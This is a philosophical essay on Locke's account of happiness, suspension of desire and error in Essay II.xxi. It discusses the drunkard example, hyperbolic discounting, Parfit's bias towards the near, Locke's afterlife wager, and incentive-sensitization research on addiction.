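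Locke introduces these sections by asking why people choose what, "by their own confession, has made them miserable" (II.xxi.56), which sounds like akrasia and gives Leisinger some support. But a person can confess this afterwards, having expected at the time to be happy, whereas the drunkard of II.xxi.35 confesses it beforehand. Taken by itself, his case is easiest to read as involving no mistake about his good, and Rickless and Moauro's amended account fits it best. Leisinger's reading fits the rest of the chapter better, but it attributes a very odd state of mind to the drunkard.

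### What needs correcting

Suppose a doctor explains to both drunkards what wine is doing to them. The one who expected little harm learns something and may stay at home. Locke's drunkard agrees with the doctor but goes out drinking as usual. If he makes no mistake, his motivation needs correcting rather than his judgement.

Suspending his desire would not be enough by itself either. The drunkard can stay away from the tavern for an hour and examine his desire, but he will reach the verdict he already holds. Locke asks of someone who sees his good but cannot move towards it, "what is he the better for seeing?" (II.xxi.67).

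Moauro and Rickless conclude that the drunkard has to change his habits until he takes pleasure in different things. He might, for instance, arrange to meet other friends at the hour when he usually drinks. Their later paper puts more weight on repeated contemplation of the absent good (II.xxi.45). Glauser also recommends further thought, but he expects it to show the drunkard that sobriety is necessary to his happiness, while Rickless and Moauro think he already knows this and needs to feel it more strongly. If Leisinger is right, the drunkard does have a false judgement to correct, but he would do better to work on it in the morning, before thirst occupies his mind.

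The dispute also affects whether Locke answered Molyneux's complaint that the first edition traced all sin to the understanding. A drunkard who knows better and drinks anyway is the kind of sinner Molyneux thought Locke had left out. If the man drinks because of a biased judgement, the fault again seems to lie in the understanding. Leisinger could reply that people are responsible for biases they might have guarded against, much as Locke holds them responsible for choosing too hastily (II.xxi.56).

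On all four readings, the drunkard is a counterexample to the view that raw desire determines a person's good. But he might think carefully and still want the wine most, so considered happiness can't mean whatever a person most wants after thinking it over. It has to mean what a person would recognise as their good, even when they want something else more.

But if the drunkard makes no mistake, he does not show that people can have false beliefs about their own good. To show this, Locke needs the other drunkard, who sincerely thinks the evening will do him little harm.

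## Considered happiness and the mistakes it corrects

A drunkard who expects little harm from an evening at the tavern could discover his mistake if he stopped to think before he left home. Locke says the most pressing uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always", because people can usually suspend a desire and examine it before acting on it (II.xxi.47). He compares suspension to standing still when one is unsure of the way, and examination to consulting a guide (II.xxi.50).

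Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad and wants to accept it that evening. She suspends her desire by leaving the email unanswered. She then examines the job by finding out what flats cost, asking herself how much she would miss her friends, and comparing the move with her other options. Locke wants people to consider both the thing itself and its consequences (II.xxi.56), as carefully as "the weight of the thing requires" (II.xxi.52), so a job abroad deserves more thought than a choice of sandwich. But people have to estimate how much a choice matters before they know how long to think about it, and they can get that estimate wrong. For example, smoking a first cigarette may seem like a minor choice.

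Locke thinks we should examine a desire to find out whether it leads towards "true and solid happiness" (II.xxi.51). He contrasts true happiness with imaginary happiness, not with pleasure. Happiness in its full extent is the greatest pleasure a person is capable of, and its lowest degree is enough ease and pleasure to be content (II.xxi.42). Satisfying a desire is therefore part of someone's true happiness if it would really please them and would not deprive them of greater pleasure later.

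Locke denies that following the result of an examination makes anyone less free. A prisoner whose chains are off and whose door is open may stay the night because it is dark outside and he has nowhere else to sleep. His reasons determine what he does, but he is still free to go (II.xxi.50). Locke also thinks that nobody could judge it better to be deceived about their own happiness (II.xxi.56). A patient may refuse to hear how long she has to live because she thinks she will be happier not knowing, but she would not want to be wrong about that. So Locke can recommend examination to everyone, whatever they enjoy.

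### What makes people stop to think

On Locke's theory, something always determines the will, so something must also determine whether people suspend their desires. If they suspend them because they first decided to, something must have determined that decision, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Locke himself criticises people whose questions commit them to an infinite series of wills, each determining the next (II.xxi.25).

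Sasaki's *On happiness in Locke's decision-making theory* presents the problem as a dilemma. If a particular desire causes the suspension, then whether a person stops to think depends on luck, because the right desire has to arise at the right moment. If nothing causes it, Locke is wrong that something always determines the will. Vere Chappell answers that nothing causes the suspension, and concludes that Locke is inconsistent. This answer does not seem to remove the luck, since a pause that nothing causes seems no more under a person's control than one caused by a desire that happens to arise.

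Tito Magri instead proposes that the general desire for happiness causes suspension. Locke says that the necessity of pursuing real happiness "establishes suspense, deliberation, and scrutiny" of each desire (II.xxi.52). Everyone has this desire all the time, so suspension would no longer depend on a person's particular desires. Sasaki objects that the desire for happiness is already active before suspension, because people try to escape pain as the first step towards being happy (II.xxi.36). If the same desire moves a man to go to the tavern and also to hold back, it cannot by itself explain why he stops to think on one day but not on another.

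Shelley Weinberg's account does better here. Viljanen (2024) reports in *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons* that, on her view, concern for long-term happiness moves people to suspend acting on their desires, though they have this power in different degrees and education can strengthen it. A man who has practised waiting may wait when someone else would not. But his upbringing, which he did not choose, may then determine whether he waits.

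Other interpreters think Locke has no answer. Antonia LoLordo suggests that he may not have known what, if anything, causes suspension, and Don Garrett calls the omission a notable gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the regress never starts, because Locke thinks that willing to will an action is simply willing it. This reading removes the regress but does not explain why one person pauses and another doesn't.

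Viljanen thinks the question matters less than most commentators suppose. He argues that freedom lies in the deliberation that suspension makes possible, and that this deliberation would be free even if conflicting desires triggered the pause without the person choosing it. This seems right as far as a person's good is concerned. If a phone call delays a man on his way out and he uses the time to think, his conclusion is as sound as it would be if he had chosen to stop and think.

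The cause of suspension matters more for blame, because Locke told Molyneux that people who choose badly could have waited. In *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, Leisinger (2021) considers a kleptomaniac who steals a necklace out of a compulsion she cannot suspend. On the standard interpretation, she may still act freely, since she would have left the necklace alone if she had willed to. Leisinger argues that Locke also requires the power to suspend and examine a desire. If Leisinger is right, she is not free, and Locke could not blame her for acting too hastily.

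### How people can be wrong about pleasure

Locke needs no value besides pleasure to explain how people can be wrong about their own good, even though they can hardly be wrong about whether they are enjoying themselves. He agrees that a present pleasure or pain is exactly as great as it feels, and says that if actions had no consequences, people would always choose what was best for them (II.xxi.58). But most actions do have consequences, and when people choose, they have only an opinion about what those will be like, which later experience can prove false. A man who buys a boat because he expects to love sailing finds out whether he was right when he sails it.

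He may even underestimate how easily they go wrong. He says elsewhere that people cannot properly enjoy two pleasures at once (II.xxi.64). So someone at a concert who thinks she would enjoy the party next door less is comparing a pleasure she feels with one she imagines. She knows how much she is enjoying the concert but could be wrong about the party.

Locke describes several kinds of wrong judgement. People undervalue pleasures and pains because they are distant, like heirs who give up a large inheritance for a small sum now (II.xxi.63). They also misjudge consequences, thinking that an action will do less harm than it will or that the harm may not happen (II.xxi.66). One drunk driver may think he risks only a dented bumper. Another knows he could kill someone but feels sure he won't.

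Locke attributes such misjudgements partly to ignorance and partly to inadvertence, which is overlooking something one already knows. He compares inadvertence to adding up an account in a hurry and leaving out several of the sums (II.xxi.67).

People can also be wrong about what their happiness requires (II.xxi.68). A man who enjoys his work may let his friendships lapse because he does not miss them, and discover when he retires that he needed them. Locke adds that people resist unpleasant steps towards happiness, because it seems absurd to make oneself unhappy in order to be happy. Someone who finds it awkward to ring an old friend after ten years may decide he can do without the friendship.

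One habit on Locke's list, discounting pleasures one has never tried, is not always a mistake. People do this because things that others praised, or that they once enjoyed themselves, have often disappointed them (II.xxi.65). A diner who has been let down by several famous restaurants has good reason to doubt the next review. Locke insists that this reasoning is false only when it is applied to the happiness of another life.

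Locke counts a judgement as wrong only if the person would have to confess the mistake, and he sets aside what he calls invincible error, which no amount of care could have prevented (II.xxi.62). Suppose a woman asks two experts about a mushroom, and both wrongly tell her it is safe. Eating it is bad for her, but the mistake is not her fault, so she has not judged wrongly in Locke's sense.

It matters when a drinker says that the wine wasn't worth the headache. During a hangover he may swear that no evening could be worth it, but Locke also says that whatever pain people feel now seems to them the worst of all (II.xxi.64). The man may therefore exaggerate his headache in the morning, just as he underrated it the night before. A fair test has to compare the wine with the headache when he is feeling the effects of neither.

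### Judging at a distance in time

Plato had made such a comparison about two thousand years earlier. In the *Protagoras* (356), Socrates says that an object looks larger from nearby than from far away. If people's lives depended on choosing large things over small ones, they would need an art of measurement to correct for appearances. Assuming for the sake of argument that pleasure is the good, he says the same of pleasures and pains, and concludes that people who seem overcome by pleasure have measured badly. Locke also compares distance in time with distance in space (II.xxi.63), but he cannot accept that measuring is always enough, because his drunkard of II.xxi.35 measures correctly and drinks anyway.

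Locke's main example is a hangover. He asks the reader to imagine that the sick stomach and aching head came the moment a man put down his glass. He thinks nobody would then touch wine, so people drink only through "the fallacy of a little difference in time" (II.xxi.63).

But the thought experiment changes more than the timing of the headache. On Locke's view even a little pain spoils a pleasure (II.xxi.64), so a headache that came with the wine would ruin the evening as well as hurt, while one the next morning would leave the evening's pleasure intact. A man could therefore reasonably refuse the immediate headache and accept the later one without undervaluing the future.

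A better test keeps the interval between the drink and its effects fixed, and asks what the man prefers at different times beforehand. Psychologists have found that preferences often reverse as the earlier reward gets closer. They commonly describe the pattern with a formula for hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what a reward would be worth if it came at once, D is the delay, k is how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards, and V is how much weight they give the reward now. Suppose k is 0.3 per hour and the man can have either a drink, worth 40, or a clear head the next morning, ten hours after the drink, worth 100.

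| Time before the drink | Weight of the drink | Weight of the clear morning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 5.7 | 10 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 14.3 |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| At the bar | 40 | 25 |

Twenty hours ahead, the drink weighs 40/(1 + 6), or about 5.7, and the morning 100/(1 + 9), or 10, so the man plans to stay sober. At the bar the drink has its full weight of 40, while the morning has only 100/(1 + 3), or 25, so he drinks. To find when he changes his mind, let *t* be the number of hours until the drink and set the two weights equal:

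40 / (1 + 0.3*t*) = 100 / (1 + 0.3(*t* + 10))

This gives *t* = 3⅓, so if the drink is at 10 p.m., his preference switches at 6:40 p.m. This can happen without him learning anything new about wine or headaches.

The reversal depends on the shape of the discount curve. Under exponential discounting, each extra hour of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so the ratio between the value of the drink and the value of the morning never changes. At 5 per cent an hour, a ten-hour delay reduces the morning's value from 100 to about 60, and the man always prefers the morning to the drink. At 10 per cent, the same delay reduces it to about 35, and he always prefers the drink.

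Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested for reversals with 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy snack such as a Mars bar or crisps. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice.

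The researchers also varied hunger by scheduling the first choice and the delivery each for either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Each of the four combinations of times was assigned to a group of 50 people. Judging by their figures, about half of the participants chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 83 per cent took one on the day. Depending on the group, 62 to 82 per cent of those who had chosen fruit changed their minds, compared with at most 8 per cent of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack.

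Hunger at the time of the first choice also affected which snack people picked. Among people who would get their snack after lunch, 44 per cent of those who were hungry when they decided chose an unhealthy one, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just eaten. This looks like the kind of mistake Locke describes, since the hungry people seem to have let a present discomfort affect their choice for a time when they would no longer feel it.

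Read and van Leeuwen deny that people switched snacks on the day because they had failed to predict how they would feel. People who chose after lunch, for a day when they would also get the snack after lunch, could judge their future appetite from their present one. Yet 23 of the 37 in that group who had chosen fruit took an unhealthy snack instead. The researchers compare them with smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they have it now, but they demand that their future selves show the self-control they won't show today.

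They explain the switch with a simpler model than the hyperbola, in which any benefit that is not immediate counts for less, half in their example. A healthy option brings 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 at each stage. If people can have either option immediately, the healthy one is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. If both options are delayed, all the benefits are halved, so the healthy one is worth more, at 112.5 compared with 100.

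The experiment compared only two points in time, so it cannot show which formula is right. It also doesn't show that the fruit was better for the people who gave it up, since one chocolate bar does little harm and may give more pleasure than an apple. But it suggests that people can abandon a plan without having made a false prediction, which is a problem for Locke's explanation of the hangover.

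### Whether caring less about the future is a mistake

A man at the bar might accept everything Locke says about the headache and still order the wine because the headache is not until tomorrow. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone like this, Proximus, who knows the facts and thinks clearly but cares less about his more distant future simply because it is more distant. Parfit calls this the bias towards the near. Proximus often puts off a mild pain even though doing so means a much worse one later. When critics say that he is choosing what he knows to be worse, he replies that he considers both how bad a pain will be and how soon it will come.

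Proximus does not regret his bias. Parfit says that even when the worse pain arrives, Proximus will at most regret having had the bias in the distant past. He will never regret having it now or having had it recently.

If Proximus is possible, Locke is wrong that people harm themselves only through wrong judgement. But Proximus does not support the no-error thesis, because he agrees that the later pain is worse for him. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, argues that every plausible theory of self-interest allows people to discount for uncertainty but not for mere remoteness. Locke can therefore still say that the drink is bad for the man at the bar, though Locke has not given the man a reason to care as much about tomorrow as about tonight.

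The obvious objection to the bias towards the near is that a pain will hurt just as much when it comes, however far off it is. Parfit considers this by far the best objection, but he thinks that egoists cannot use it. An egoist holds that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself, so he cares less about some pains because other people will feel them, even though those pains hurt just as much. If the egoist may consider who feels a pain, then Proximus, who is biased towards the near, can ask why he may not consider when it is felt.

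The egoist might answer that his own future pain will hurt him, while another person's pain will not. Parfit replies that this only shows that time and personal identity are different, and does not explain why personal identity should matter and time should not. This reply applies to Locke to the extent that he appeals to each person's desire for their own happiness. Someone who thought that everyone's pain mattered equally could make the original objection without facing this reply.

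Some philosophers find it obvious that timing in itself cannot matter. Henry Sidgwick thought the ordinary idea of pursuing pleasure rationally included equal concern for all parts of one's life. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly mistaken, because most people have strong preferences that conflict with equal concern.

Parfit imagines a hospital patient who wakes up unable to remember whether he has had his operation. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had the ten hours yesterday, although that means more pain overall. If this preference is not irrational, the timing of pain can matter, and it is hard to say why its nearness should not matter too.

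One difference is that nobody can change the past, so there is little point in worrying about it. But Parfit points out that a prisoner who cannot escape being tortured this afternoon does not feel as though the torture were already over, even though he can no more change this afternoon than the past. Another difference is that the bias towards the near often leads people to act against their interests, while nobody can act to move a pain into the past. Parfit replies that an attitude can be bad for someone without being irrational, as grief can. That is fair, but people still have a reason to weaken that bias if they can.

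Later philosophers have not agreed on an answer. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time seem rational and others do not. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* proposes that preferring pains to be past is neither rational nor irrational. If so, the patient's preference does not help to defend Proximus's. But this only removes Parfit's comparison, and critics of Proximus still have to say what is wrong with him.

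The bias also has defenders. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* compares it with the special concern people have for friends and family. Ahmed's *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018) says the best justification for the bias is that less of the present person will be left in the distant future. But it argues that the standard version of this argument supports only a kind of discounting that others could exploit.

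The man in the table shows how such exploitation might work. Ten hours before the drink he prefers a clear morning, so he pays a friend a pound to keep his wallet for the night. An hour before the drink he pays another pound to get it back. He ends up at the bar, as he would have without either deal, but two pounds poorer.

This objection applies only to people whose preferences reverse. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* reports general agreement that hyperbolic discounting is irrational, but much less agreement about whether near-bias itself is irrational or only the inconsistency it can cause. An exponential discounter who always preferred the drink would never pay for the first deal.

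Locke's appeal to confession works best for people who change their minds and wish they didn't. David Hume, whom Parfit quotes, described resolving a year ahead to choose the greater good, giving in as the moment approached, and regretting this "natural infirmity". Locke could hold such people to a standard they already accept. But if he told Proximus that the wine would do him more harm than good, Proximus would agree and keep drinking.

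## How much relativism remains in Locke

Two neighbours might avoid every mistake on Locke's list and still want different lives. After equally careful thought about how to spend their free time, one might choose books and the other hunting with hawks. Locke denies that these choices show that either man is failing to pursue his good, because "the same thing is not good to every man alike" (II.xxi.54).

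The same goes for the patient with sore eyes, whose physician left him to weigh the pleasure of wine against the pleasure of sight. Suppose he weighs them while sober, knowing that wine will blind him. If wine would still please him more, it is good for him. Another patient with the same complaint, who loves painting, would be right to give up wine.

Locke makes the same point about whole ways of life. Trying to please everyone with riches or glory, he says, is like trying to satisfy everyone's hunger with cheese or lobsters, which some people find disgusting (II.xxi.55). He then imagines people as insects that live for a season. Some are bees that delight in flowers, others are beetles that prefer different food, and they can choose different things "and yet all choose right". A bee could still choose wrongly by eating what the beetles eat, so the comparison supports the variation thesis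 but not the no-error thesis.

But Locke says that people can all choose right in this way "supposing them only like a company of poor insects" who will cease to exist. He introduces the scholar and the hawker with a similar condition, that all human concerns end with this life, though he thinks they do not.

### The argument from the afterlife

Locke's argument for a common end keeps his hedonism and draws on several sections of the chapter:

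1. What is good for a person is pleasure, and complete happiness is the greatest pleasure that person is capable of (II.xxi.42).
2. It is at least possible that people who live well will be endlessly happy after death, and that people who live badly will be endlessly miserable (II.xxi.70).
3. This happiness would please everyone, however much their tastes differ (II.xxi.65).
4. No pleasure or pain in this life bears any proportion to endless happiness or misery (II.xxi.60).
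5. So anyone who thinks carefully about their own pleasure will prefer to live well, whatever their tastes.

If the argument works, it defeats the no-common-standard thesis, which assumes that when people's preferences differ, no standard rests on everyone's preferences. According to Locke, the scholar and the hawker both want to be happy, so each has a reason of his own to follow the rules that lead to endless happiness.

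Locke supports the third premise by saying that God can surely make happy the people he means to make happy. Even if they kept their different tastes in heaven, he says, its manna "will suit every one's palate". This is hard to deny only because it describes heaven by its effect. A bee's heaven might be full of flowers while a beetle's had none. The only thing they would certainly share is the way to get there, so the common standard for conduct comes from God's rules for admission rather than from anything everyone enjoys.

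God's rules presumably leave room for taste. Locke contrasts study with hawking, and debauchery with sobriety (II.xxi.54). A God who rewards good lives might condemn debauchery but permit both study and hawking.

The step to the conclusion resembles the wager of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. Locke compares four outcomes:

| | There is an afterlife | There is no afterlife |
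|---|---|---|
| Good life | Endless happiness | An earthly life, then nothing |
| Wicked life | Endless misery | An earthly life, then nothing |

Locke claims that the worst that can happen to the good man is the best that the wicked man can hope for, so the good man risks nothing (II.xxi.70). This is true only if their earthly lives are equally pleasant. A man who gives up wine in the hope of heaven loses the pleasure of drinking it if there is no heaven.

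Locke also says that a good life would be the better choice even if it were nothing but pain, and for this he needs a different argument. Let *E* be the extra pleasure that a wicked life would bring on earth, *H* the difference in value between heaven and hell, and *p* the probability that they exist. A good life is then the better bet when

*p* × *H* > *E*

If *E* is 1,000 and *H* is a million, *p* must be more than one in a thousand. If *H* is infinite, as in the case of the believers who neglect heaven for trifles, any probability above zero is enough, so Locke thinks he can rely on a bare possibility.

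But it is easy to think of other possibilities. A god might reward people who enjoyed his wine and punish those who refused it, and nobody can be certain that this is false either. Both ways of living then carry some chance of infinite happiness and of infinite misery, so the formula no longer favours one over the other. To restore his conclusion, Locke would have to show that a god who rewards virtue is more probable, but he deliberately leaves probability out of this argument. Elsewhere he does argue that reason can discover God and our duties to him. But as Driscoll (2026) points out in *Locke's Account of Reason and Happiness*, Locke never argues for an afterlife from reason alone.

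The infinite stakes cause another problem. A young man who plans to drink until he is forty and then reform also has some chance of heaven. If any chance of infinite happiness is infinitely valuable, the formula gives him no reason to reform sooner.

### If there is no afterlife

Locke accepts that if this life is all there is, "Let us eat and drink" would be the right conclusion (II.xxi.55). Frykholm and Rutherford (2013), in *Hedonism and Virtue*, think this would align him with Hobbes. They mention that Isaac Newton, on first reading the *Essay*, accused Locke of leaning towards Hobbes.

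People could still be wrong about their own good. The patient might choose wine and find, once he is blind, that he misses his sight more than he ever enjoyed drinking. People would still share the formula "choose what will make you happiest", though following it would lead them to different choices. If a debauched man had examined his life thoroughly and really did enjoy it most, nobody could truthfully tell him that sobriety would be better for him.

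Locke might reply that such men are rare, since he believes that the wicked have "the worse part" even on earth (II.xxi.70). In *Ethica A*, an unpublished essay of 1692, he considers someone who gives up a meal to save a starving man. The pleasure of eating the meal ends with it, but the giver enjoys his gift whenever he thinks about it. If everyone were like this giver, kindness would be good for everyone without any reward after death.

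But this depends on what people enjoy. A man who gives away his lunch may spend the afternoon hungry and no more pleased with himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Locke's view, many people fail to appreciate the pleasure of doing their duty or are not moved by it, and that God provides rewards and punishments as an extra incentive for them. Without an afterlife, these people would lose that incentive, and Locke could only advise them to try to acquire a taste for giving.

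### Retraining taste

Locke thinks people can change their tastes through practice, as with bread and tobacco, and that they should "correct their palates" (II.xxi.69). Thinking about a purpose can also make an unpleasant thing easier to bear, as when the thought of getting well helps a patient swallow foul medicine.

This complicates the physician's advice about wine. Suppose the patient gets 60 units of pleasure a year from wine and 50 from his sight, and can't have both. The physician's rule favours wine. But if the patient could learn to get 20 units from tea, he would have 70 by keeping his sight and drinking tea. Wine is best for him only if he couldn't get more pleasure by keeping his sight and acquiring a new taste, allowing for the unpleasantness of acquiring it. Locke calls the physician's answer right without mentioning this condition, but his later remarks on taste require it.

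Locke needs no standard besides pleasure to say that a wine drinker would be better off with a taste for tea. Even if the wine drinker despises tea now, that doesn't reduce the pleasure he would feel after his taste had changed. One taste is better than another for a person if having it would bring them more pleasure over their life, including pleasures that come from health or, if Locke is right, from heaven. The comparison is hard to make in advance, because the wine drinker can only imagine what it would be like to enjoy tea.

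This standard also has a consequence that many people will reject. Suppose a servant who cannot leave a cruel master learns to enjoy serving him. If pleasure is the only measure and nothing else in her life gets worse, her new taste is an improvement. Someone who thinks she was better off resenting him needs another measure.

### "True intrinsic good"

Locke seems to offer another measure of the good when he says that people should make their tastes fit "the true intrinsic good or ill that is in things" (II.xxi.53). He also complains that fashion and bad education have misplaced "the just values of things" (II.xxi.69). If a thing is good for a person only because it pleases them, it seems odd to ask them to fit their taste to its goodness.

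The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bitter medicine, which a patient might avoid because of its taste but would value once he learned what it does. The medicine can restore his health before he likes it. The "intrinsic good" in a thing may therefore be its real power to bring pleasure, directly or through its effects, rather than its reputation or the first impression it makes. This reading removes the circle and agrees with Locke's statement that people call things good for their "aptness to produce Pleasure in us" (II.xxi.42).

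On this reading, the phrase adds no independent standard, because the same thing can have different powers in different people. A peanut, for example, really does nourish one child and make another ill. The phrase also doesn't support those who pity the contented servant.

Driscoll argues that Locke attaches different degrees of happiness to things themselves, with friendship and philosophy near the top. Grapes please people while they eat them or look forward to eating them, whereas the pleasure of friendship lasts longer. This may be true of most people, but a hermit who finds company exhausting gets little pleasure from friendship, lasting or not, and Locke's definition gives no reason to say that it is good for him anyway.

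Another passage seems closer to appealing to a standard independent of individual taste. Someone who chooses too hastily "has vitiated his own palate", and the "eternal law and nature of things" will not change to suit him (II.xxi.56). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a fixed law determines which things are worth pursuing. The passage could also mean only that a person's tastes don't change the effects of what he chooses, since Locke has just mentioned the sickness and death that follow from a ruined palate. A man who acquires a taste for something poisonous will still be poisoned. But Locke is explaining why people deserve punishment, so he probably means God's law as well as the laws of nature.

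### Good and moral good

Locke defines moral good separately from good in general. An action is morally good if it conforms to a law and the lawmaker rewards it for that reason, and morally evil if it breaks the law and brings punishment (II.xxviii.5). The reward or punishment must be something the action would not have produced by itself (II.xxviii.6). For example, a fine for drunkenness counts as a punishment, but a hangover does not.

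Frykholm and Rutherford distinguish moral good from what Locke calls moral rectitude, which depends only on whether an action is lawful. If God commands honesty, a woman who returns a wallet she found acts rightly whether or not she gains anything. But returning it is good *for her* only if doing so brings her some pleasure, now or later.

Locke recognises three kinds of law: God's law, civil law and the law of opinion. The law of opinion consists of the standards by which people in a particular place praise conduct as virtue or condemn it as vice. These standards can differ between countries, while God's law is the same everywhere. So Locke accepts some relativism about reputation but none about what is morally right.

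The distinction helps with the case of Smith, who enjoys breaking her promises. Locke imagines asking three people why promises should be kept (I.iii.5). A Christian says that God requires it and has power over eternal life and death. A follower of Hobbes says that the public requires it and the state will punish anyone who disobeys. An ancient philosopher says that breaking one's word is dishonest and beneath human dignity. In the Christian's answer, God's command makes Smith's conduct wrong, and his power makes it bad for her.

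According to Frykholm and Rutherford, Shaftesbury, a younger philosopher, objected that the prospect of reward was too weak to explain or sustain a commitment to virtue. He may be right, since someone who keeps promises only for the reward doesn't seem very honest. But this is an objection to Locke's account of virtue, and it doesn't show that the reward wouldn't make honesty good for Smith.

### Whether human beings have a natural end

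Some scholars think Locke never combined these ideas into a consistent theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Aaron's view that "two theories compete" in Locke's mind. In one, reason discovers duties that bind people because God has authority over them, while in the other, only pleasure and pain give people reasons to act. J. B. Schneewind also finds the two irreconcilable, and thinks Locke must have realised this.

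Locke already held both views in his 1660s lectures on natural law, and he never abandoned either. They need not conflict if God's authority creates the obligation and his rewards provide the motive. Schneewind's criticism is stronger where Locke suggests that duty can move people without reward. In the same lectures, Locke says that people obey a pirate out of fear but should obey a king for conscience' sake. The encyclopedia reconciles this with his hedonism by treating conscience as a source of pleasure, the kind enjoyed by the man who gave away his meal.

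Frykholm and Rutherford read Locke as a consistent hedonist. On their reading, a life is good because of the pleasure in it, and God supplies a common standard by promising a pleasure large enough to be the best choice for everyone. Locke calls the careful pursuit of happiness "the highest perfection of intellectual nature" (II.xxi.51), but they deny that he measures a person's good by this perfection.

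Zorzi (2024), in *Natural Teleology in John Locke's Ethics*, argues instead that Locke keeps the older belief in natural teleology, according to which human beings have an end that reason can discover from their nature. D. C. Schindler had accused Locke of abandoning this belief, so that God's law merely adds rewards to things from outside. Locke denies that people can know the inner essence of a human being, but Zorzi replies that, for Locke, they can still know their relations to others, just as they understand what a father is more clearly than what a man is. One of these relations is being answerable to God for their actions. By thinking about these relations, people can discover that they are made to love God and their neighbours.

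Zorzi treats the comparison with insects as a false premise. He argues that the old philosophers failed to find the highest good because they did not properly acknowledge their relationship with their Creator. He is right that Locke does not think people are like insects that perish after a season. But Locke says the old debate is futile because pleasant tastes depend on the palate, "wherein there is great variety", and he does not mention the philosophers' ignorance of God there.

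An earlier passage supports Zorzi better. Locke writes that God mixed pleasure with pain in this world so that people who found no complete happiness in created things would seek it in "the enjoyment of him" (II.vii.5). On this account, God made human beings so that only he can fully satisfy them, and heaven is more than a prize for good behaviour. The passage also partly explains what the manna is, since everyone would be enjoying the same thing.

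Frykholm and Rutherford could accept this passage, because what people find in God is still joy. The disagreement would then be about whether enjoying God is the highest good because it pleases people most, or whether it pleases them most because it is the highest good. Locke's definition of good favours the first answer. Either way, someone who did not believe in God would need another reason to think that everyone shares an end.

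Driscoll looks for such a reason in this life, and complains that Zorzi says little about differences between people. He discusses Thomas West's proposal that bees and beetles stand for different kinds of people, each with its own highest good. A bee might be suited to philosophy, while a beetle is not. Driscoll thinks that Locke is describing people who follow their inclinations because they have not trained their tastes. But West's proposal fits the comparison better, because Locke says that the insects all choose right, which would be a strange thing to say about people who had neglected their training. Driscoll also concedes that a beetle may never love flowers for their own sake, though some beetles may learn to appreciate sweeter things. If so, training can bring people's tastes closer together, but some people will still be right to live differently.

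## Wanting, liking and valuing in addiction

Locke thought that practice changes what people want by changing what they enjoy, as with bread and tobacco. Research on addiction suggests that repetition can also strengthen a desire while the pleasure stays the same. If so, a person can want something more and more although it does them no more good than before, even by a hedonist's standard.

A heroin user may want the drug, wish he didn't want it, and think his life would be better without it. A defender of a preference-based account has to decide which of these attitudes, if any, determines what is good for him. It might be the desire for what he enjoys or finds appealing, the desire he wants to act on, or the desire that matches his values. Some economists see no conflict, because they treat his drug use as part of the plan he thinks best.

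### How a drug can become more wanted than liked

For much of the twentieth century, researchers thought that people first took drugs for pleasure and later kept taking them to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that this does not explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also does not explain why many people relapse months or years after their withdrawal has ended.

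The two psychologists proposed their own theory in 1993, and the later paper defends it. It combines three claims:

1. In vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent drug use sensitises the mesolimbic system, a set of brain pathways that use the chemical dopamine. The system then reacts more strongly to the drug and to cues that the person connects with it.
2. This change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug.
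3. Dopamine in this system makes people want rewards, especially when they meet a cue, but does not produce the pleasure of having them.

Together these claims imply that a sensitised person will want the drug more and more when something reminds them of it, whether or not they enjoy it.

The first evidence for the third claim came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions, the rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but they still reacted normally to a sweet solution in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that stimulate their dopamine receptors may develop strong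 new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling or shopping.

Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean something different from the everyday word. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this kind of wanting can be unconscious. It also depends heavily on circumstances. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, but start to crave a cigarette near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. They would presumably enjoy a cigarette just as much earlier in the flight.

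Robinson and Berridge say that their theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking as people become addicted. Critics have often assumed that it also requires people to enjoy the drug less, a misreading that Robinson and Berridge partly blame on a diagram in their 1993 paper, which showed liking in decline. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So a hedonist can say that the strength of these drinkers' desire was a poor measure of the pleasure they got from drinking, but not that they got none.

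In an experiment with rats, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. If getting what one wants were always good in itself, each shock would have done the rats some good. Robinson and Berridge think that in a few extreme addictions, people may want something they don't like at all.

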